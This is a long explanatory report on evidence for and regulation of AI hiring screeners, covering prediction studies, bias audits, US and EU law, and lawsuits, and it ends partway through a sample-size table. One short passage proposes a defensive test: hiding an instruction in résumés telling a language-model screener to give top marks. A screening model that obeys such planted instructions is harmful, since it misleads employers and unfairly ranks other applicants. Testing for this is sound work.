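Later reviews also found that people often tie with formal methods but seldom beat them. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formal methods were about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht's summary of its 136 comparisons, the formal method was clearly better in 46%, the two were close in 48%, and people were clearly better in 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 comparisons, statistical methods did better in 52% and people in 10%.

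### Combining information about job applicants

Most of those comparisons concern health and behaviour. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) collects the studies on hiring and university admissions. The figures below are correlations between the prediction and what happened later. A formula usually predicts best for the people whose data were used to build it, so the stricter column estimates how well it would predict for new people.

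| Outcome | Samples | Formula | Formula, stricter estimate | Human judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The human judges knew the jobs and organisations, and many had more information than the formula. Kuncel and colleagues think the judges did worse than the formula mainly because they were inconsistent. A recruiter may treat experience as decisive for one applicant and hardly consider it for the next. Earlier research found that a formula using the weights a judge usually gives each factor predicts better than the judge, because it applies those weights every time.

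In five of the nine job performance samples, the researchers simply gave every component equal weight. But the components included test scores, interviews and work simulations, and people had collected much of this information. The evidence therefore supports having people gather good information and then combining it with a fixed formula. It's much weaker support for the bank's screener, which uses only résumés. A language model may also lack the formula's main advantage, consistency, since Chen and Xiao found that a new layout could change which of two candidates a model chose.

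Some human methods are also much better than others. In the revised estimates by Sackett and colleagues, structured interviews were the best single predictor of job performance, well ahead of unstructured ones. A structured interview uses part of the formula's method, because the questions and scoring are fixed in advance. If a vendor shows that its software beats a recruiter's quick skim, it still hasn't shown that the software beats a structured interview. Structured interviews do take more time. If each one lasts half an hour, interviewing 1,000 applicants takes 500 hours.

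### The cost of waiting

Suppose half of the bank's applicants would do well and it hires the top 10%. If scores and performance follow bell curves, a method whose scores have a correlation of 0.28 with performance yields about 69 good employees per 100 hires. A correlation of 0.44 yields about 80. At 200 hires a year, the bank hires about 21 fewer good employees for each year it delays adopting the more accurate method. Those jobs go to people who do them badly instead of to capable applicants.

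Waiting also leaves existing discrimination in place. In a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. For the largest study of this kind, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, they found discrimination against distinctively Black names in 7% of positions.

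Software doesn't automatically do better. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the pymetrics positions it could test, although the vendor tried to remove bias from every model. Pooling all positions hid this, because the overall selection rates of 52.5% for Black and 58.3% for white applicants satisfy the four-fifths rule. The 10.6% isn't comparable to the 7%, because Kline and colleagues compared equally good résumés, while the pymetrics figure comes from real applicants who may have differed in other ways. Some of the 108 companies may also have used algorithms to screen applicants.

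This is a good case against leaving recruiters to their instincts, but a weaker case for an untested product. The 0.44 is an average over formulas that researchers had checked against outcomes. Smart Check beat caseworkers in internal tests but did no better than they did in its pilot. The bank could also start scoring its interviews consistently next week, without buying anything, and test the screener in the meantime. That test may not take long, since PSG's trial of AI interviews took applications for only about four months. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) note that employers and policymakers seldom combine information by formula, so many of them could still make this cheaper improvement.

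### Does the scoring decide the winner?

Recht accepts Meehl's evidence but calls the contest "rigged". Once everyone agrees to score predictions by average accuracy, the scoring rule determines which prediction is best, which Recht calls "metrical determinism".

Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 60 of them would do well. A common way to score a forecast is to take its distance from the outcome (1 for doing well, 0 for not), square it and average over everybody. If a rule gives all 100 people the same probability p, its error is

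0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p²

Suppose 60% of people with the same data will do well. If a recruiter gives each of them the same probability p of doing well, the average squared error is smallest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.24. Suppose instead that the recruiter feels confident about half of them and says 0.9 for those and 0.3 for the rest. If the hunches have no basis, 60% of each half will do well and the error rises to 0.33. Recht shows that for any score averaged over people, the best forecast for people with the same data depends only on how often such people succeed, so it is a statistic by definition.

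Meehl's finding is still informative, because the proof concerns an ideal rule that knows the true rates. A real rule has to estimate them from past cases and can get them wrong. The scoring also allows recruiters to say 0.6 for everybody. The studies show that real rules usually estimate the rates well enough and that real experts usually stray from the best forecast.

Large employers also naturally care about averages, because the average error rate reflects how many people they misjudged. Recht's best answer is that a score includes only what somebody chose to put into it. A doctor or a judge may consider benefits to the person in front of them that the score leaves out. The people affected also care more about their own case than about the average. An employer can partly address this by giving extra weight to wrongful rejections, but it can't score something it doesn't record.

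Recht also lists practical limits. Rules become less accurate as populations change, and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well. Staff who always defer to software may lose the skill to notice this. These points don't favour human judgment in general, but they mean that evidence of a formula outperforming people is only good for a limited time.

### When people know something the formula does not

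The recruiter's hunches in the example might be right, but the files are identical, so the recruiter would need information from outside them. If 90% of the first half and 30% of the second half did well, the recruiter's error would be 0.15, well below the rule's 0.24.

Meehl imagined a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, according to a table, but has a broken leg this Friday. An observer who knows about the leg should overrule the table. But Meehl argued that somebody can still count how often people are right when they claim to have spotted such an exception.

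Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found in *Discretion in Hiring* that managers who more often overruled a job test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. Managers who make many exceptions seem to mistake ordinary cases for exceptional ones. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites the study as evidence that following an algorithm can lead to better applicants.

But an average over all exceptions can hide a useful minority. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a way to look for one. They group cases that no model of a chosen type can tell apart, then check whether an expert's opinion still predicts the outcome within each group. If it does, the expert must be adding information, and the final prediction can use the opinion for that group alone. On a chest X-ray task, the algorithms were better on average, but the method identified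 in advance a group of nearly 30% of patients for whom human judgment improved the predictions.

The bank could try this with recruiters. Among hires with nearly the same screener score, it would check whether the recruiter's rating separates good employees from the rest. It would still have no outcomes for the people it rejected, and Alur and colleagues set such cases aside. Recruiters are also less likely than doctors to have extra information, unless they have spoken to the applicant.

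### Accuracy and the right to decide

"Against Predictive Optimization", a 2024 paper by Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, raises a different objection, that predictive accuracy alone doesn't make it legitimate for an institution to base important decisions about people's lives on predictions. Recht quotes its point that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem neither explains the problem nor helps anyone find better interventions. For example, a court can predict who will miss a hearing without learning whether a reminder or a bus ticket would get them there.

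Some evidence suggests that predicting who is at risk does not by itself help them. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. An observational study suggested that Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts had weak or no effects. Both programmes identified students at risk, so the benefit probably depended on what the staff did next. The bank also has to choose how to act on its predictions. If applicants without telephone experience get poor ratings, it could reject them all or find out whether a week's training makes up for the missing experience.

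An older objection is that a group's record is no guide to any individual in it. The psychologist Gordon Allport complained in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. The statistician Bradford Hill later gave the strong reply that if every patient is unique, a doctor can't learn from earlier patients either. A recruiter who distrusts career gaps is also generalising from past cases, but from fewer of them and without keeping a record.

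The legitimacy argument is probably weaker for hiring than for detention. A court could release a defendant and offer support, but a bank with 200 jobs and 2,000 applicants must reject most of them, and every method of choosing involves some guess about who will do well. Still, an employer owes applicants an explanation of why a résumé template should count against them, and greater accuracy doesn't provide one. Recruiters who reject people after a few seconds owe them an explanation too. The argument therefore supports criteria that an employer can state and defend as relevant to the job, whether a person or a program applies them.

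### One model, many employers

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20% of capable applicants. If they make their mistakes independently, all five will reject only about 3 capable applicants in 10,000 (0.2⁵). If they all use the same model, all five will reject the same 2,000 in 10,000. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so none of them could detect the difference with its own test.

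The pymetrics data show a milder version. For each position, the vendor trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in its database, based on how they played the games. It kept an applicant's game data for 330 days and used the data in the model for any other position the person applied for. Most positions had different models, but similar models tend to produce the same result from the same data. In 42 cases, companies shared the same model.

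The models rejected about 42% of applications on average. If ten models each rejected applicants independently at that rate, fewer than 2 applicants in 10,000 would get ten rejections. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 4% were rejected from all ten. This calculation is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but the researchers' baseline accounts for that, and the observed rate of rejection from every position was above the baseline for every number of applications. Few applicants were rejected repeatedly in this way, since 84% applied only once.

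The pymetrics researchers ran the same analysis on the data from Kline and colleagues and found that rejections looked independent. They suggest that the extra agreement may be distinctive of centralised screening. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Kline and colleagues had designed their résumés to be equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, and good recruiters at different firms would often reject the same weak ones. The pymetrics researchers had no measure of quality, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done well. Recruiters can share prejudices too, for example against an accent. But a flaw in a shared model can affect the same applicant at several employers, while a recruiter's bad morning affects decisions at only one.

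*Hiring AI Promised Objectivity. It Delivered a Single Point of Failure*, by pwalimbe, claims a simulation showed that reusing old scores had deprived applicants of more than 40,000 chances to advance. The original study contains no such result. In the study's calculations, 11,513 more applications from Black applicants and 29,320 more from Asian applicants would have succeeded if, in positions with adverse impact, each group had been recommended at the rate of the most successful one. Those add up to 40,833, which is probably where the figure comes from, but they measure racial gaps, not the effect of reuse. The vendor also reused game data, not old scores, and each model calculated a new score from that data.

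The study's researchers simulated what would happen if people applied more widely. They had 495 models assess 939 applicants, and no one was rejected by all of them. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 models. Because people can't apply for every job, the researchers also drew random sets of jobs from those that similar applicants had applied for. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. However, a recommendation only gets an applicant in front of a recruiter.

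### Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Alur and colleagues found that human judgment added substantial information even when several models agreed. A human reviewer might therefore catch errors that the models share, but only if they form an independent opinion.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how biased AI recommendations affect people's hiring choices. In each task, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all about equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations so that they could control the bias. After exclusions, the study had 528 participants and 1,526 completed tasks. The table shows how often participants' choices favoured white candidates for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

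| AI's advice | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Strongly biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Strongly biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly. Even those who called the recommendations poor changed their choices in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious associations first seemed to shift choices by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

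Recruiters may follow AI recommendations less readily than the experiment suggests. The participants were recruited online, and most had little hiring experience. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie and didn't lead to a worse choice. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether people would follow a clearly bad recommendation. The researchers also discarded 15% of the original tasks because someone had picked the unqualified candidate, which suggests that some participants may have paid little attention.

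People don't always follow software's recommendations. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* cites research on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time. Liu and colleagues describe a trial in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested employment programmes. An employer can't assume that people will follow the software or that they will ignore it, so testing the software alone doesn't show how good the final decisions will be.

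Many employers still rely on human review. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they never reject an applicant without it. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by the researchers who ran the experiment, argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough because reviewers can adopt the AI's biases. The researchers still want to keep people involved, since they can take responsibility and respond to unusual cases.

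A recruiter reviewing the scores can add nothing by approving everything, or make the decision worse by overruling a good score on a hunch. Kuncel and colleagues suggest recording the reason for every departure from the formula, so that someone can check later which departures were right. They also suggest averaging several raters' opinions, which reduces inconsistency.

The bank can run a simple test of whether its recruiters judge applications independently of the screener. It could have them judge one random sample without the screener's score and another with it. If they agree with the screener 70% of the time in the first sample and 98% in the second, seeing the score removes most of the disagreements they would otherwise have had, and their review adds little independent judgment.

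## What happens when applicants and regulators challenge a hiring tool?

The bank decides whether to run checks like these. An applicant who suspects the screener rejected her unfairly can't run them, because she doesn't have the software or the other applicants' files. In the United States she can sue, and the bank may then have to show a court that its screener measures something the job requires. Some regulators also demand evidence before anyone complains.

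### Disparate impact

American law recognises two kinds of job discrimination. Disparate treatment is deliberate. Disparate impact occurs when an employer's rule applies to everybody but shuts out one group more than another without a good enough reason.

The Supreme Court recognised the second kind in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black workers more often than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. As the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts, lower courts had found no deliberate discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Even if the test measured intelligence well, Duke Power lost because it had not shown that the jobs required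 what the test measured.

Congress wrote this kind of liability into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. A case now has three steps, which would go roughly as follows if a woman sued the bank:

1. She must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The gap in the screener's first month, 30% of men against 21% of women, would arise by chance less than twice in 1,000 times.
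2. The bank must then show that the screener is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the bank succeeds, she can still win by showing that it refused to adopt an equally effective method with less impact, perhaps a structured interview.

The bank's AUC of 0.74 matters only at the second step.

### What the 1978 Guidelines require

Title VII doesn't define "job related". In 1978 four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, supplied details in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. Under the rule, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. A ratio just above or below 0.80 therefore doesn't prove whether an employer complied with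 the law.

An employer whose selection process has an adverse impact must validate it. It can do so by showing that scores correlate with important parts of the work, that the test is a fair sample of the work, or that it measures a trait the work demands. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, a correlation study alone involves 34 "essential" items of documentation. The employer has to describe the outcome it used and how it was measured, and report any correction for a narrow range of scores. The bank would have to explain how its supervisors arrived at their ratings, which it could leave out when it reported an AUC.

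### The federal government's retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). According to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*, the order directs federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact. The order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue, and its main effect on them is to remove the prospect of government help.

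The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further in June 2026 and called the Guidelines unconstitutional. It argues that almost any job requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results was illegal discrimination.

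The Office argues that courts should presume aptitude tests and similar requirements are job-related, and that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The bank's 0.74 would more than meet that standard. An applicant who proposed structured interviews instead would also have to show that they cost no more, which is hard when interviewing 1,000 people takes 500 hours.

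The worry about race-based adjustment has some basis, since Raghavan and colleagues found vendors adjusting their models until groups passed at similar rates. But validation allows an employer to keep a useful test despite unequal results, without adjusting anything by race. If courts adopted the Office's reading, employers would feel less pressure both to equalise results and to find out whether their tests work.

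The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law, so employers can still lose disparate impact cases. The Office itself describes the Guidelines as still in effect. The EEOC's July 2026 agenda includes a final rule to rescind them, according to *The Big Ten*, a review by the law firm Constangy. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC had apparently not completed the rescission by early December 2026.

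The federal government's personnel office, OPM, calls the Guidelines unlawful and has already removed them from its hiring regulations. But it kept the requirement that selection methods be job-related and rest on a sound analysis of the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair, defends the same principle in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), where she writes that the test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires.

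The rules on record-keeping may matter more to applicants than the four-fifths rule. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, reports that in June the White House renewed its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029. But the EEOC's July agenda also includes a proposal to drop those requirements. If employers stop recording applicants' race and sex, nobody will be able to calculate the selection rates a case starts with.

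### Settlements and complaints

In the clearest case, which involved no machine learning, the EEOC sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired people to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, including more than 200 qualified Americans. One applicant had noticed the problem by applying twice with details that were identical except for the date of birth. Only the application with the later date got an interview. In 2023 the company settled for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on the facts.

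*EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the employment law firm Seyfarth Shaw, reports that the EEOC had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. The firm presumably doesn't count a fixed age limit as AI. The distinction matters for evidence because changing one date immediately reveals a fixed age limit, whereas a learned preference may depend on dozens of details in a résumé.

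The interview-software vendor HireVue used to analyse applicants' facial movements as well as their words. A privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had stopped the facial analysis, without any ruling requiring it to. The company said its language analysis had improved and the facial analysis now added little to its predictions. If this is correct, applicants had been having their faces analysed for very little gain in accuracy.

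In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed another complaint against HireVue in Colorado, on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for the software company Intuit and had applied for promotion. She alleges that Intuit refused her request for human captioning in a HireVue video interview, then rejected her and advised her to practise "active listening". The claims have not been proven, and both companies deny them. HireVue also says that Intuit did not use its AI assessment for this job. If that is correct, she may still have had a right to captions, but the case would not be evidence about AI scoring.

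In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which began in a California court in January 2026, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold, a recruitment software company, gathers information about applicants and secretly scores their likely success from 0 to 5. They argue that these scores are consumer reports, like the credit reports that banks use for loans. Federal law gives people the right to see such reports and dispute errors in them, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove discrimination. Eightfold denies the allegations and says it uses data that applicants or employers supply. A win for the plaintiffs would let applicants see their own scores, which they rarely can in other disputes.

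### Mobley v. Workday

The largest case concerns Workday, whose software more than 11,500 organisations use to handle personnel matters such as job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and every employer rejected him. Four others who joined the case say they each applied for hundreds of jobs and were rejected almost every time.

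The court has so far ruled on whether the case can proceed, not on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Mobley argues that Workday, though not the employer, acts as the employers' agent. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that the judge allowed the case to go ahead in July 2024. The EEOC had supported Mobley at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the agency cited its own guidance on adverse impact in AI, which it later deleted.

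In May 2025 the judge provisionally let people aged 40 or over join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 did so. The standard for this provisional step is low. After both sides have exchanged evidence, a defendant can ask the court to break up the group, and the court then applies a stricter test of whether its members are in a similar position (Labor and Employment Law Insights, 2025). Black applicants have also asked to sue as a class, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

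Workday responded on 10 November 2026 with two filings that oppose the proposed classes and ask the judge to break up the age group (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). If the judge agrees, the 15,000 would have to pursue their claims individually (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

The Justice Department's opinion may matter less for age claims. Its Office of Legal Counsel expressly set them aside because the Constitution treats age differently from race. Age discrimination law is also already easier on employers, who can defend a practice by showing that it relies on a reasonable factor other than age.

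### Why applicants rarely have the evidence

Rejected applicants usually get only a rejection email, or no reply. Suppose a fair screener passes 20% of applicants, and a biased one passes 17% of those over 50. The chance that an older applicant gets ten rejections in a row is 11% with the fair screener and 16% with the biased one, so ten rejections are almost no evidence of bias. She needs the results of hundreds of other people, along with their ages. Employers and vendors hold those results, and often nobody has recorded the ages.

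The Workday case shows how hard it is to test hiring tools for age bias, even after a court orders both sides to share evidence. According to Workday, the data that it and others handed over contains no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. Without ages, the plaintiffs cannot calculate an impact ratio, although graduation dates might allow a rough estimate. The missing data also means that nobody has shown the tools to be fair. In January 2026, the plaintiffs complained that Workday's documents were late or incomplete and asked for six more months. The judge criticised their lawyers' handling of the case.

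A member of the age group must also show that one of Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened her. Of the three features the filings discuss, one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI assessed most of the 15,000. An applicant can hardly tell whether it assessed her, since the web page where she uploads her résumé may look the same whether the features are on or off.

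Workday also says that plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Most applications fail at both groups of employers, so applicants would mostly report rejection or silence even if the software had changed who got the few interviews. A useful comparison would need interview rates for older and younger applicants in each group.

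Workday's strongest argument may be that recruiters at each employer make the decisions. The plaintiffs would then have to show how closely recruiters followed the software, which probably varies between offices. Studies disagree about how closely people follow such recommendations, and none shows what happened to a particular applicant.

### New York City's audits

A law can avoid some of these problems by making employers publish figures before anyone sues. New York City's Local Law 144 does this by requiring yearly bias audits by an independent auditor. Employers must also tell applicants about the tool at least ten working days before using it.

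The audit consists mainly of impact ratios. If the tool scores people instead of passing or rejecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The groups are the sexes, racial and ethnic categories, and combinations of the two, so the audit would have revealed the bank's problem with Black women. The auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

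Using the median can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose the bank scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group scores above the median. The audit's ratio is then 1. But if the bank interviews only the top 100 and 80 of those are men, the selection rates are 8% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

An audit can also combine records from several employers that use the same tool. That may be the only way to get enough data, but pooled figures can look fair even when the results for some positions are not, as happened with pymetrics. The law also sets no pass mark, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool.

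The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool predicts job performance, so a tool that picked applicants at random could comply fully. This requirement is narrower than the one in *Griggs*, where an employer whose test produced unequal results then had to defend the test itself.

Few employers publish audits. The research that Sharma and Molamohammadi cite for the 5% figure found 18 audit reports among 391 employers. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not use such tools. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A bank that treats the score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders then can't tell an exempt employer from one that is hiding a bad result.

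New York City did little to find violations. In an audit of the city's enforcement published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where city officials had found one. The city relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. Fines could add up quickly, since Mills gives the maximum as $1,500 per violation per day, but an employer that expects no inspection has little reason to worry about them.

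### What other rules demand

Lawmakers elsewhere have taken different approaches, and most don't specifically require evidence that a tool predicts job performance.

| Rule | Evidence or action it requires | Proof that scores predict job performance? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Title VII | A defence of the practice, once an applicant has shown disparate impact | Often, under the 1978 Guidelines | In force; the EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines |
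| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly independent audit of impact ratios | No | In force |
| EU AI Act | Testing, documentation, suitable data and human oversight | Not specifically | Employment duties due in December 2027 |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Notice, an explanation after rejection, and a chance to correct data and seek human review | No | Due in January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | No excuse for discrimination on the ground that AI was involved | No | Provision in force since October 2026 |
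| UK data protection law | Fair, accurate and limited use of personal data | Not specifically | In force |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating the benchmark itself. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that filters job applications, the developer must test it against metrics and thresholds that were chosen in advance and suit the system's intended purpose. This would stop the bank's developers from choosing a pass mark after seeing the result. The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, which should lead developers to consider applicants whom the employer never hired. Developers must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

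The developer still chooses the metric, and for hiring tools it can usually certify its own compliance without an outside assessor. It could report how well its tool predicts supervisor ratings and argue that this metric suits the tool's purpose. A regulator might disagree, but probably only after employers had started using the tool. Employers' duties include assigning competent people to oversee the tool, keeping its logs and telling applicants about it. A rejected applicant will often be able to ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

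These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. A separate ban on software that infers people's emotions at work has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety uses.

Colorado moved away from testing in 2026, when it replaced a 2024 act that had not yet taken effect. The act would have required employers to assess the risks of high-risk systems and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The new law relies on telling people about automated decisions and letting them challenge the result. An applicant who learns why the software scored her badly can correct a wrong date in her employment history, but she can't tell whether people like her get low scores more often, because the explanation covers only her own case.

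Mills describes Connecticut's provision as the strictest state rule on employers' liability, because employers can't use AI's involvement as a defense. The bank therefore couldn't blame its vendor, but an applicant would still first need evidence of discrimination.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, audited several providers of AI recruitment tools with their consent and reported the results in November 2024. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from details such as their names. Some vendors had used these guesses to check for bias, but the Office considered the guesses too inaccurate for that. It made almost 300 recommendations, and the companies accepted all of them at least in part. Rejected applicants could not have discovered these problems from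 outside, and an audit of selection rates might not have revealed them either.

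## What evidence would justify using a system to hire?

Most of these rules leave the employer to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose the bank withdraws its screener, commissions a new one, and wants to be able to defend it. The bank gets about 2,000 applications a year for 200 call-centre jobs. Recruiters choose 400 applicants for a structured interview, and the bank hires half of them.

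### The job, the claim and the pass mark

The bank starts by analysing the job. Someone listens to calls, reads complaints, and asks experienced agents what separates a good call from a bad one. Suppose this shows that agents have to identify the caller's problem, find the right rule, explain it and write a note the next agent can use, and that a degree makes no difference. Zhao and Wei put job analysis first because it determines what the system should predict. The bank decides to measure the share of an agent's calls after which the caller doesn't ring back about the same problem within a week. It compares agents only with others on the same shift, over their first six months.

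Next the bank writes down what it wants to claim. Mukundan and colleagues propose a document called a Validity Case, in which an institution states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it and the limits on its use. The institution also states what it will do if the evidence fails, such as narrowing the use, collecting more evidence, withdrawing the claim or reconsidering past decisions. The bank's claim is that, among applicants who meet the basic requirements, the score predicts how well they will solve callers' problems. The claim doesn't cover diligence or honesty, or jobs in sales. The decision is whom to interview, which also means rejecting 1,600 people a year.

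The bank then sets its pass marks before anyone sees the results. It requires a correlation of at least 0.20 between scores and performance. If half of the applicants would do well and performance follows a bell curve, choosing the top fifth by a score with a correlation of 0.20 yields about 61 good agents per 100, compared with 50 from choosing at random. The score must also improve on the predictions from recruiters' own ratings, because Zhao and Wei want new tools to be compared with a strong existing procedure. The bank also sets limits on impact ratios, including those for combinations of traits.

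### What each kind of test can support

Zhao and Wei's evidence ladder has six levels, and each supports a limited claim.

| Level | Evidence required | What the bank could then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Extracted facts match the source | The software reads résumés correctly |
| Pair | Predictions for one applicant and one job match a defined label, with errors reported by group | Scores go with the recorded label |
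| List | Independent judges find that the shortlist includes suitable people from the whole pool, in a stable order | The shortlist misses few suitable applicants |
| Case | Judgments rest on job-related evidence that experts have checked, with tests for unequal impact | The score is a sound basis for choosing whom to interview |
| Workflow | Logs of actions, delays, costs and human corrections | The process works with the bank's recruiters |
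| Outcome | Records of offers, starts, performance and retention | People chosen this way do well in the job |

The old screener's AUC of 0.74 was evidence at the pair level. Even tests on live users may support less than they seem to. Zhao and Wei describe a recruitment platform whose new ranking method raised a measure of clicks and responses by 17% over nine working days. This is good evidence about recruiters' behaviour, but not that anyone hired better people. The job site Jobindex studied how recruiters used its recommendations over 17 months and 41,390 jobs, but it didn't measure later job performance either.

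Outcome records aren't enough to establish that the software caused an improvement. The employer also has to assign applicants to methods at random or justify another way to rule out alternative explanations. The levels rank how much a claim covers, not how well researchers did the work. A result near the top doesn't replace the tests below it, because the bank might hire better agents on average even if its software misreads every two-column résumé.

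### Tests that need no performance data

The bank can find some faults within days. It submits 200 old résumés twice, because language models can give different answers to the same input. It then changes the names, typefaces and file formats. Zhao and Wei suggest adding unrelated candidates to the pool to see whether anyone's rank changes much. The bank should also hide an instruction in a few résumés to give them top marks, since researchers have found that such instructions can change a language model's screening decisions. If the system fails these tests, the bank can drop it before it affects any applicant.

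### A silent run

For the next year the software scores every new applicant, but recruiters, interviewers and supervisors don't see the scores. Some hospitals tested Epic's sepsis model this way. If supervisors knew the scores, they might give high scorers the easier shifts, which would make the scores look accurate. The bank stores each score and the software version on the day the application arrives, so that later information can't affect the score.

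The bank soon learns how many résumés the software can't read and how many people from each group it would pass. It takes longer to learn whether the scores predict performance, because each new agent needs six months on the telephones. The bank has to record performance as unknown for applicants the recruiters reject. Zhao and Wei warn against treating such gaps as failures.

The silent run also shows where the two methods disagree. Suppose the recruiters and the software each choose 400 of the 2,000 applicants to interview, and 250 people are on both lists. Then 150 applicants would get an interview only if the recruiters chose, and another 150 only if the software did. The other 1,700 would get the same result either way.

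### How many people a study needs

Researchers commonly plan a study to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the correlation is as large as they expect, the study has an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no correlation, it has a 5% chance of reporting one anyway. The number of people needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / z)² + 3, where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

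For r = 0.20, z is about 0.203, so n is about 194.

| Correlation to detect | People with known performance |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 783 |
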